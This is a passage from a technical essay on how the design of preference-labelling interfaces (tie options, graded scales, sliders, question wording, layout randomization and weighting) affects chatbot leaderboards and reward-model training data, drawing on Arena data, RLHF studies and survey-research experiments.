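Users, rather than chance, determine which model is in-flow. They can switch at any time, so many are probably talking to a model they already like. They may also recognize its style even though its name is hidden. The earlier conversation contains that model's own answers, so it may suit that model better than its rival. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* offers some evidence for this from the site now called Arena. Gemini models did better in later rounds when a Gemini model had won the previous round. The results for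 GPT models were mixed.

What happens after a vote could also influence how users vote. If a SEAL user prefers the new response, the site suggests switching models. After a tie, the conversation continues with the in-flow response. Users who want to keep their current model therefore have a small reason not to choose the new response. LMArena treats the two sides alike after a tie by drawing two new models and giving each the previous answer from its own side.

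Scale AI's regression includes a term for the in-flow model. Like the order term, it adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever model is in-flow. This keeps a popular model from gaining just because it is in-flow more often, as long as the in-flow advantage is the same for every model. If one model's users are more loyal than other models' users, the term corrects too little for that model.

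The term also can't show why in-flow models win. Suppose half the users like model A and talk to A, the other half like B and talk to B, and everyone picks their favourite 70% of the time. The in-flow model then wins 70% of comparisons, even if the earlier conversation has no influence. Showing the responses only once both are ready would not change this. Scale AI could instead assign the model for the earlier conversation at random, or run comparisons only on the first message of a new conversation, with both models drawn at random.

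### Arena's new interface

Arena's layout changed when its website was replaced on 27 May 2025, but other changes make it hard to isolate the layout's effect on votes. LMArena's data include 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July, a period that covers both sites. The new site also let people continue a conversation after voting and vote again, and about 30% of the votes in the data are second or later votes. LMArena also listed better performance, fewer errors and a new voting experience in its launch announcement. Over the same period, the share of coding and other hard prompts rose, partly because LMArena had changed the model that sorts prompts into categories.

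Keeping only the first vote in each conversation would remove one of these differences, but not the others. LMArena's analysis doesn't compare left and right wins before and after the switch, so it doesn't estimate how much the new layout changed the position effect. If LMArena had run both sites for a few weeks and randomly sent each visitor to one, it could have measured the effect of the whole redesign, though not of the layout alone.

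## Choosing the rating scale

After reading both responses, annotators have to fit their opinion into one of the available answers. A symmetric rating scale favours neither response, but it still affects how often annotators pick a winner, how large the difference between the responses appears, and sometimes what annotators think they are judging.

### From a felt difference to an answer

Suppose an annotator who compares *a* with *b* feels some difference between them. This difference is latent, meaning the collector sees only the answer. It averages *d*, the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores, but varies from one judgment to the next. If that variation follows a logistic distribution and annotators choose *a* whenever the difference is above zero, the result is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

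A tie button adds a threshold η. Annotators choose *a* if the felt difference is above η, choose *b* if it is below −η, and call a tie in between. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, apply this model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, to Chatbot Arena:

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\eta), \qquad \Pr(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\eta).$$

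The remaining answers are ties. A graded scale works the same way with more thresholds. If τₖ is the threshold between grade *k* and the grade below it, then

$$\Pr(\text{grade } k \text{ or higher}) = \sigma(d-\tau_k).$$

To allow for a position effect, an analyst adds the order term *ab* from the earlier model to *d* in both formulas.

If an annotator feels a difference of 0.3 in favour of *a*, a forced choice records a win for *a*. A choice that allows ties, with a threshold of 0.5, records a tie, and a seven-grade scale with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5 records "about the same". The table shows what many annotators would answer if the average difference were 0.5.

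| Answer | Forced choice | Choice with ties | Seven grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| For *a* | 62.2% | 50.0% | 11.9% much better, 15.0% better, 23.1% slightly better |
| Neither | – | 23.1% | 23.1% about the same |
| For *b* | 37.8% | 26.9% | 15.0% slightly better, 7.2% better, 4.7% much better |

Extra grades help most when one response is much better than the other. In this model, the information in a label is proportional to one minus the sum of the cubes of the answer probabilities. When two responses are equally good, 100 forced choices give as much information as 85 choices with ties allowed, 78 answers on a seven-grade scale, or 75 on an infinitely fine scale. When their scores differ by 2, just 34 seven-grade answers match 100 forced choices, because almost everyone picks the same response and only the grades show how much better it is. These figures assume that annotators use the same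 thresholds and judge equally carefully on every scale.

A tie button also forces the analyst to decide what to do with the ties. In the example, dropping them leaves *a* with 65% of the wins, which suggests a difference of 0.62 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives 0.47. The size of the error depends on how readily annotators call a tie:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 1 |
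|---|---|---|
| Share of ties | 23% | 44% |
| Estimated difference, ties dropped | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Estimated difference, ties as half-wins | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Estimated difference, threshold model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So two collections with the same annotators and responses could report different gaps only because one set of instructions encouraged ties. Ameli and colleagues also describe a model by Davidson (1970) in which adding a tie button reduces both sides' wins in proportion, so dropping the ties does no harm. Data from a single pair of responses can't establish which model is right, since either can fit any one set of win, loss and tie rates.

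### What a draw says about two models

Both models predict that ties are most common between chatbots with similar scores. However, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of ties in 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes hardly changed with the gap between the chatbots' ratings. The exception was the most unequal tenth of pairings, where ties were 4 to 11% less likely.

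The prompt had more effect on draws. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both get it right.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether draws help predict later votes. They used four rating systems that update after every vote and normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping the updates for draws made predictions 0.5 to 3.0% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no real difference, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer votes.

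The flat relationship between tie rates and rating gaps is weaker evidence against thresholds than it looks. If 35% of votes between equal models are ties, the threshold model predicts 33% ties at a gap of 100 rating points and 26% at a gap of 200. A decline of 4 to 11% would fit the model if the most unequal pairings were about 100 points apart, but would be too small if they were 200 points apart.

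The results on prompts point to a simpler explanation. A rating describes a model's average over many prompts, while a voter compares two particular responses. Two correct answers to an easy question are equally good, even if one model is much better overall. A draw is then an accurate judgment of the responses but gives little information about the models. This explanation also fits the finding in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that versions of the same model draw more often than unrelated models, since their answers are more alike.

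A single tie threshold for the whole leaderboard can't represent these differences. When Ameli and colleagues fitted one to Chatbot Arena, the errors for ties exceeded 10% under both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's. Letting each language model contribute to the threshold of its pairings cut the errors about a hundredfold. The better fit shows that some pairings tie more often than the scores predict, but it doesn't explain why they do.

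Discarding ties may therefore do little harm to a leaderboard. But a reward model learns from individual responses, and a tie is evidence that two responses should have similar scores. The usual training loss can't use that evidence, and developers often delete ties before training. They could instead include the threshold model's tie probability in the loss, or count each tie as half a win for each response, which also moves the two scores closer together.

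### The formats in use

| Format | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Every label names a winner; quick to answer | Hides indifference, so position or chance may settle close pairs |
| Choice with ties | Separates close pairs from clear ones | Tie rates depend on each annotator's threshold |
| "Both are bad" | Flags prompts on which neither response is usable | Doesn't record which bad response is better |
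| Even number of grades | Records strength without allowing a tie | "Slightly better" mixes weak preferences with guesses |
| Odd number of grades | Records strength and indifference | The middle grade can also mean "I don't know" |
| Slider | Records small differences | Starting point and personal habits affect the number |
| Separate ratings | Show how good each response is | Equal ratings hide small preferences |

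"Both are bad" records that the responses are poor without comparing them. It differs from a tie because two bad responses can still be very unequal, for instance if one is useless and the other dangerous. A collector who needs both the comparison and the quality judgment can ask which response is better and then whether the better one is acceptable, which takes one more click.

### Forcing annotators to choose

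Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of points removes the possibility of a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a scale to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. Annotators could rate either response as slightly better, better or much better. They could choose a seventh option, "neither response is valid", only when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

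Combining the answers reintroduced many ties. Three to five annotators labeled each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. The rounded average was zero for 22% of pairs, usually because the annotators had favoured different responses. The researchers excluded these pairs from the training data, along with another 10% on which even the three most similar answers were too far apart.

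This selection raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the increase doesn't show that forcing a choice made individual labels more reliable.

The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if two seemed equal in every other way. This is probably better than letting them pick whichever comes first, because it gives both positions the same chance. But it records indifference as a preference for brevity, which a reward model can learn from the text, whereas it can't learn a preference for position when the order is randomized.

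Whether a tie button reduces the position effect depends on how position influences people. If being first adds 0.12 to the felt difference in every comparison, the button hardly helps: two equal responses show a position effect of 6.0 percentage points under a forced choice and 5.6 points with a tie threshold of 0.5. If only indifferent annotators choose by position, the button could remove the effect. A collector can tell these cases apart by giving the button to a random half of annotators and comparing the position effects in the two groups.

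People who can't call a tie may also look for another way out. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022, compared six interfaces with 360 participants. Each participant used one interface to steer a program towards good text summaries or good photo colours. Every interface had an "I don't know" option:

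| Interface | Options shown | Ties possible |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | One | No |
| Choice | Two | Yes |
| Several sliders | Several | Yes |
| Strict ranking | Several | No |
| Ranking with ties | Several | Yes |
| Ranking with labelled distances | Several | Yes |

For text summaries, participants who had to give a strict ranking chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank options equally. With photos, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. So removing ties did not make participants more certain. If Ou and colleagues had also removed "I don't know", some of those answers would presumably have become arbitrary rankings.

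Comparisons also took about half as much time per summary, because choosing between two summaries took about as long as rating one on a slider. Song and colleagues similarly found that simply choosing between translations was quicker than marking errors.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with labelled distances, which recorded the most ties and, by their account, led to the best results. But a screen with several options contains more pairs than a screen with two, so it gives more opportunities for ties. The results are also harder to compare because the interfaces used different optimization programs, although these had performed similarly in simulations. For text summaries, the ranking's reported advantage over the other two rankings, measured by the program's estimate of what users liked, was too small to distinguish from chance.

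Of the 635 people who took part, 275 were excluded, some for answering too quickly, which left 360. A speed filter may remove more people from a fast interface than from a slow one, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their interface. The task also differs from labeling a fixed dataset, because each answer changed what the participant saw next.

### Using the extra grades

Grades only help if the analysis uses them. Anthropic's early eight-point labels, for example, were reduced to binary ones for training, which discards all information about the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping that information in a reward model, with *m* equal to 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better. One subtracts *m* from the score difference inside the usual loss, which pushes the two scores at least that far apart. The other multiplies the whole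 loss by *m*, so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the ordinary loss and subtracting *m* both scored 91.5, while multiplying by *m* scored 92.7. Multiplying doesn't require assuming how many units of reward "much better" is worth, which may be why it scored higher. The best weights depend on where annotators put their thresholds. In the seven-grade example, for two nearly equal responses, the three grades carry evidence in the ratio 1 to 1.7 to 2.1, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 would give too much weight to the stronger grades.

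Whether a coarse scale is good enough also depends on the purpose. *Simple Surveys* (2019) collected ratings on a two-point scale, a five-point scale and a 100-step slider, for questions such as how funny an animal clip was. The two-point scale was the worst at predicting what individuals liked, but it predicted the overall ranking about as well as the slider. Averaging over many people recovers small differences that no single coarse answer shows. A reward model with one label per pair can't rely on that averaging the way a leaderboard can.

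### Sliders and the direction of the scale

A slider needs a starting point, and the starting point can influence the answer. Suppose a slider runs from −50 for *a* to +50 for *b* and its handle starts at −20. An annotator who sees no difference tries to move it to zero but stops at −2. If the collector records only which side the handle is on, this annotator's answer is counted as a preference for *a*.

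Randomly starting the handle at −20 for half of the comparisons and at +20 for the other half balances this advantage. The gap between the two average answers, four points in this example, measures the effect of the starting position. But an indifferent annotator still votes for whichever side the handle started on, so the individual labels remain noisy.

Starting the slider handle in the middle favours neither side, but it pulls answers towards a tie and makes an untouched slider look like a deliberate answer. Hiding the handle until the annotator clicks on the line avoids a visible starting point. The midpoint is also ambiguous, because it can mean indifference or uncertainty. Participants in Ou and colleagues' study may have used it much like the "I don't know" box. The test found no significant difference between the two, but was too weak to rule one out. Ou and colleagues advise giving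 indifference and uncertainty separate controls.

The direction in which a slider or list of grades runs matters. In Wang and colleagues' guidelines, the options run from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", so an annotator who tends to pick options near the start of a list would favour Response 1. However, the labels lean slightly towards Response 2, and this lean has several possible explanations.

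If one end of the scale always stands for the left response and the other for the right, randomizing the responses' positions already balances any preference for one end. It can't separate that preference from a preference for the response shown in a particular position, because each end always goes with the same position. Reversing the scale at random, independently of the responses' positions, separates the two preferences.

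Reversing a horizontal scale, though, puts the left response's grades on the right, and some annotators will click the wrong side. A vertical list can run in either direction without this conflict. Keeping the direction fixed for each annotator further reduces these mistakes, provided there are enough annotators to balance the two directions. The software must record the direction and the slider's starting point, and translate every answer back to the response it favours.

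### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether preferences inferred from separate ratings match direct choices. One group of 13 workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose one response from each pair or called the two equal. When three workers' answers were combined for each item, the two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs.

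| Separate ratings | Direct choice: equal | Direct choice: response 1 | Direct choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as about 60% contradictory feedback, but most of the disagreement is milder than "contradictory" suggests. The two methods favoured opposite responses in 14.2% of pairs, while in 45.0% one method produced a winner and the other did not. Agreement was still poor, at 40.8% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each method produced each answer.

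However, different people used the two methods, and people often disagree even when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because two sets of combined answers should agree more often than a single worker agrees with a majority. The method may therefore still matter, but most of the inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement between people.

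They also found that when workers rated two responses side by side on the 1 to 7 scale, the implied preferences disagreed with those from separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both methods used ratings, so a switch from ratings to choices can't explain the disagreement.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated each response on five-point scales and then stated a preference. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. This figure probably overstates how well the two methods would agree if people used them independently, because annotators who have just rated one response higher may feel obliged to prefer it.

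Even so, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that direct comparison picks up finer differences. This is plausible under the threshold model, since two responses can both deserve a 3 and still differ by almost a full grade.

Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair, which could also produce many such preferences by chance. Suppose annotators see no difference and each picks one of the two "slightly better" options at random. Three annotators would all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three would always agree, so every such pair would show a consistent preference. The rule favouring shorter responses would add more. The 45.5% is therefore an upper limit on how often comparison revealed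 a difference in quality that the ratings had missed.

Conversely, the overall preference was zero in 7.4% of cases even though the helpfulness ratings differed. Annotators could not choose a tie. These zeros must therefore come from averaging answers that favoured different responses, so they don't show that any individual was indifferent.

A cleaner test would randomly assign annotators from one pool to rate or to choose, and have a second group repeat the choices. The effect of changing the method would then be how far agreement between raters and choosers falls below agreement between the two groups of choosers.

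The method can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model, then asked people to compare the picks with a reference model's answers. When people chose directly, the picks based on choices won 45.1% of the time, those based on ratings 39.2%, and unselected answers 33.9%. When people rated answers separately, the picks based on choices improved on unselected answers by 4.3 points and those based on ratings by 5.0. Training on choices clearly helped when the test used choices, but the 0.7-point advantage for ratings is well within chance for 553 prompts, so there is little sign that training on ratings helps when the test uses ratings.

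### Wording the question to suit the algorithm

The question above the scale can also change the answers. A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people form preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use this effect to make people's answers match the algorithm's rule, instead of looking for an algorithm that matches people.

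The participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching a goal. Under the partial return rule, the preferred path is the one where the vehicle earns more points while it is on screen. Under the regret rule, it is the one where the vehicle's decisions come closer to the best possible ones. A path that detours for a coin may be preferred under partial return but not under regret.

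The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. Each group had nine people. The question about outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the question about decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people already judged paths largely by regret.

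In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to promote a third rule, based on where the vehicle could be expected to end up. It had no significant effect on conformity to that rule, but it moved people's preferences significantly towards the regret rule. So someone collecting preference labels can't assume that a new wording will have its intended effect.

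Training had stronger effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another ten to calculate regret, and each group practised using its rule. Both groups then followed their rule more closely than the control group did. When other participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, training still worked for partial return but not for regret, which was more tiring to learn. In another experiment, displaying each path's partial return or regret shifted people's choices, even though nobody told them to use the number.

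These experiments are small, and their tests compare individual labels, which overstates certainty when each person gives dozens of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the rules mostly coincide for single chatbot responses, so the findings are more relevant to long conversations and to agents that take many steps.

The case for fitting the wording to the algorithm is that every question, including "Which do you prefer?", leads people to judge in some way. If the algorithm treats the answers as judgments of decisions, it makes sense to ask about decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this changes how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. They could check the outcome in their game because they had taught everyone the same point system. Reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions usually led to good play more often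 than those learned from answers to the control question.

The opposing worry is that annotators may have no settled value to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often construct preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. It cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the results dramatically, and it treats giving the same answer to equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference. It also notes that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking which response is more informative would make these annotators more consistent, but it would leave out the emotional support and actionability that two of them cared about.

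The worry is stronger for chatbots than for the grid game, because chatbots have no known point system to check the result against. Better conformity can't serve as that check, because annotators told always to choose the shorter response would fit a simple model almost perfectly, and the reward model would learn nothing about quality. Even in the game, training people in partial return made their labels fit that rule better, but the behaviour learned from those labels was worse than the behaviour learned from the control group's.

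Rewording the question to suit the algorithm is reasonable when the collector can say plainly what the new question measures and wants to measure it. For example, "Which answer contains fewer factual errors?" suits a reward model of accuracy, but the developer should not then present the scores as general human preference. A collector who rewords the question this way should test the trained model by asking people which response they would rather have received. If the new wording improves the model's fit to the labels but not its results on this test, the labels have become easier to predict but no more useful.

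## Randomizing the interface and interpreting the average

A collector who can't decide between two layouts or three rating scales can assign them at random, as with position, and see how each one changes the outcome. But averaging the results over interfaces isn't fair in the way that averaging over both orders is.

### Why equal weights are fair for position

Suppose annotators choose response *a* with probability *p*₁ when it is first and *p*₂ when it is second. Averaging over both orders with equal weight gives a win rate of (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 for *a* and the rest for *b*. Exchanging the names *a* and *b* doesn't change the calculation, because it only turns one order into the other. Two identical responses therefore get 50% each, however strong the position effect is, which no other weights guarantee.

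Narrowing the columns doesn't swap the two responses the way reversing their order does, so there is no symmetry that makes equal weights the fair choice for wide and narrow layouts. The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the collector counts layouts. If the collector splits the narrow layout into phone and tablet versions and weights all three layouts equally, the narrow layouts' share of the average rises from half to two thirds.

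Rating scales raise the same problem. In the earlier threshold example, with the same difference of 0.5 between the two responses, *a* won 62.2% of forced choices but only 50.0% of answers on either the scale with ties or the seven-grade scale. An equal mixture of the three gives 54.1%, which is not the expected result for any of them. If forced choices supply 60% of the labels, the mixture gives 57.3%.

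A few interface settings come in mirror-image pairs, such as the direction of a scale or the side on which a slider starts. Weighting the two versions equally is as fair for these settings as it is for position.

### Two layouts with different winners

Suppose response A beats response B 60% of the time in wide columns but only 45% of the time in narrow ones. If *w*ₖ is the share of labels from interface *k* and *p*ₖ is A's win rate there, the overall win rate is

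$$\bar p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k .$$

| Share of labels from the narrow layout | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 45% |

A wins if the layouts have equal weight and loses if the narrow layout has 80% of the weight. Each figure is correct for its own weights. This kind of average is a mixture estimand, meaning that the quantity the study estimates depends on the proportions in which it mixed the interfaces.

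The layout may change which response wins because it changes how much a style attribute matters. Suppose response A presents its facts in a table, which is easy to read in wide columns but breaks apart in narrow ones, and response B uses paragraphs. Randomizing the layout doesn't remove the table's influence, because A contains the table in both layouts. On the log-odds scale, A leads by 0.41 in the wide layout and trails by 0.20 in the narrow one. If the responses are otherwise equally good, those numbers are the effects of the table, and they average about 0.10. A constant position effect cancels on this scale because it adds *b* in one order and subtracts *b* in the other, but the table's effects in the two layouts need not cancel.

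The labels also can't show how A would do without the table. They would be the same if A's content were worse by 0.4 and the table added 0.8 in the wide layout and 0.2 in the narrow one.

The weights can also shift unintentionally. If annotators work twice as fast in the narrow layout and the collector pays by the hour, a 50–50 assignment of annotators produces twice as many labels from the narrow layout as from the other. A's overall win rate then falls from 52.5% to 50%. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns from this mixture, so the software should store the interface with every label.

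Weighting the layouts by how often a product's readers will see them can give a better average. If 80% of readers will see narrow columns, the weighted average of 48% is more relevant than the equal-weight average of 52.5%. But random assignment measures the narrow layout's effect on the average annotator. People who read on phones may have different tastes, and weighting the layouts doesn't correct for that.

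### Evidence from split-ballot surveys

Survey researchers have long studied this problem with split-ballot experiments, which randomly give two halves of a sample different forms of a question. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes a famous one that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Of those asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 75% said no. Of those asked whether it should forbid them, only 54% said yes, although the two answers seem to mean the same thing.

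The difference is even larger in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asks whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared two versions of the question from 1985. Of 762 people asked about "assistance to the poor", 64.7% said "too little", compared with 19.3% of the 719 asked about "welfare". The gap is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5. The gap was nearly the same in 2014, when the figures were 62% and 19%, according to the polling centre AP-NORC (2020).

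The equally weighted average of the 1985 figures is 42%, but it doesn't measure support for spending on either welfare or the poor. Smith found that the two wordings brought partly different considerations to mind. Support for spending on the poor was usually more closely related to people's political views and their attitudes to redistribution, while "welfare" also seemed to evoke waste and bureaucracy. The survey had no direct question about waste, so Smith inferred this from answers about taxes and trust. If that inference is right, the two questions measure partly different opinions, and averaging the answers doesn't give a more accurate estimate of a single opinion.

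The weights can determine whether the public seems to want more spending or less. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, subtract the percentage who say "too much" from the percentage who say "too little". In 2018 the result was +66.0 for "assistance to the poor" and −15.3 for "welfare". Weighting the two wordings equally gives about +25, but the average would be negative if more than 81% of respondents got the "welfare" version.

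Not every change of wording matters this much, and Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception. In a 1989 experiment about a speech by an "admitted communist", 34% would forbid the speech and 35% would not allow it. A collector therefore can't assume either that two interfaces will give different results or that they will give the same ones.

### Evidence from conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher draws at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the usual estimand, the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute *j* changes from ℓ₀ to ℓ, averaged over the other attributes:

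$$\sum_{a_{-j}} \pi(a_{-j})\,\big[\bar Y(\ell,a_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,a_{-j})\big].$$

Here *a*₋ⱼ is a combination of the other attributes, π is its weight, and *Ȳ* is the average probability of being chosen. For preference labels, the attribute of interest is which model wrote the response, and the interface takes the place of the other attributes.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, show how much π can matter. They reanalysed a study by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates with 13 attributes. The original study made every value of an attribute equally likely. Two thirds of its Republican candidates were therefore neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. For congressional candidates, the estimated effect of being a woman depended on the weights:

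| Weights for the other attributes | Effect of being a woman on the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | −0.09 points |
| As among Republican legislators | −1.98 points |
| As among Democratic legislators | +5.69 points |

The last two figures depend on a model of the original answers, which was used to simulate the experiments. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted estimates from the original data, the effects for congressional candidates kept their signs. But for congressional and presidential candidates combined, the confidence intervals were about three times as wide as in the simulations, and both included zero. Choosing the weights before collecting data gives more precise estimates than reweighting afterwards.

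Changing the weights barely changed the average effect of gender for presidential candidates, because that effect hardly depended on the other attributes. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that two weighted averages of an effect differ only if the effect varies across conditions and the weights differ. In the two-layout example, A's win rates differ by 15 points between the layouts and the narrow layout's weight rises by 0.3, so the average falls by 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points.

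Peterson's study, which they also reanalysed, is closer to an interface experiment because it varied how much respondents saw about the candidates. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 61.8 percentage points when each other fact appeared 20% of the time, but by 38.4 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Annotators who see only part of each response may likewise rely more on what they can see, such as formatting.

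De la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of the conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 made all values equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of weights. Researchers who average over interfaces should give a theoretical reason for how they weight them.

### Designing an interface experiment

A collector should vary only a few factors, limited to those that will differ in actual use or are in real dispute. Two layouts, three rating scales and two orders already make 12 combinations.

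Giving each annotator one randomly chosen interface for the whole job prevents carry-over between interfaces. Otherwise, someone who has just used seven grades might apply the same idea of a "slight" preference to a scale with a tie button. If there are too few annotators for this, each can complete one block of comparisons in each interface, with the order of the blocks randomized. Because each annotator then uses both interfaces, many personal habits cancel out, but the first comparisons after a switch need a separate check for carry-over.

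It helps to show the same pairs of responses in every interface. In their experiment on training annotators, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave every group the same pairs and reassigned any excluded participant's pairs to a replacement. The groups may still differ in who remains, because an interface that causes more exclusions leaves a more strongly selected group. The collector should therefore report exclusions for each interface.

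A study has to balance position within each interface, not just overall. If A appeared first mostly in the wide layout, a position effect would look like an effect of width. Conjoint studies often assume that the order of profiles has no effect, which would be a poor assumption for a tool like Copilot Arena.

An analyst can extend the order-effect Bradley-Terry model to interface *k* by writing

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(i \text{ beats } j \text{ in } k)=s_i-s_j+(u_{ik}-u_{jk})+a\,b_k .$$

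The term *u*ᵢₖ is the extra score that item *i* gets in interface *k*, and *b*ₖ is the order effect there. Each item's *u* terms average to zero across interfaces under the chosen weights. The model has no separate term for the interface, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. An interface can affect which response wins only by interacting with the responses or with their positions, so the experiment has to estimate these interactions. In the two-layout example, A's advantage over B is 0.61 larger in the wide layout.

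Each response in reward-model data appears too rarely for the analyst to estimate its own *u* term. The analyst can instead estimate how winning is associated with length, or another style attribute, separately in each interface. An interface may also shrink all the differences between responses by a similar factor, for instance if annotators pay less attention. That would make the labels less informative without changing the expected ranking.

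The results should include a win rate, a margin of error and the number of labels for each interface, along with the weights used in any average. Readers who prefer other weights can then calculate their own average, with some loss of precision. For example, 1,000 labels split equally between two layouts have an effective sample size of about 735 when the layouts are weighted 80–20, according to the formula in de la Cuesta and colleagues' paper.

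### What the experiment costs

With two interfaces and a fixed number of labels, each interface gets half of them, so its win rate has a margin of error 1.41 times as wide as the overall one. Comparing the interfaces costs more. Detecting a difference of a given size between two halves of the data takes about four times as many labels as detecting a departure of the same size from 50% in the whole. For one pair of models, 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires roughly:

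| A's win rates in the two interfaces | Difference | Total number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 340 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 780 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 3,100 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 points | 19,600 |

These numbers assume independent labels. If each annotator uses one interface and gives 20 labels, the correlation of 0.05 used earlier raises the 340 labels to about 660, from 33 annotators.

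Crossing several factors in one experiment takes fewer labels than running a separate experiment for each. In a balanced design with two layouts and two scales, every label contributes to both comparisons. The collector needs a full-sized sample for each combination only to test whether the layout's effect depends on the scale.

### One documented interface or several

A single interface is cheaper, easier for annotators to learn and easier to describe. It also makes results comparable over time. The General Social Survey has included a question about welfare since 1973 and one about assistance to the poor since 1984, and it reports the results separately. This let Smith and Son see that net support for welfare spending rose from −49.3 in 1994 to −15.3 in 2018. If the two series had been pooled, giving the "assistance" version to 60% of respondents instead of half would have raised the 2018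 figure by eight points without any change in opinion. The redesign of Arena's website caused a similar problem.

But using one interface is also a choice of weights, because it gives that interface a weight of 100%. If A wins only in wide columns, a collector who never tries narrow ones won't find out. Smith took the gap between the two spending questions as a reason to use several measures, because a social scientist who saw only the "welfare" answers might conclude that the public didn't care about the poor.

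*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes the stronger argument that genuine preferences should stay the same across equivalent ways of measuring them. In one of its tests, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The test varied the prompts, not the interface. It used only three pairs of prompts and had no control that repeated the same wording, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the differences.

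The argument applies only when the interfaces are meant to measure the same thing. Two widths of the same layout probably measure the same thing, so if a preference reverses between them, that is a reason to distrust the label. Questions about accuracy and overall preference measure different things, so both answers can be right even when they differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets with different underlying rules. In their example, judging outcomes teaches an algorithm that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judging decisions teaches it that buying the ticket was a mistake. Pooling the two sets of labels without recording which question produced each label would obscure that distinction.

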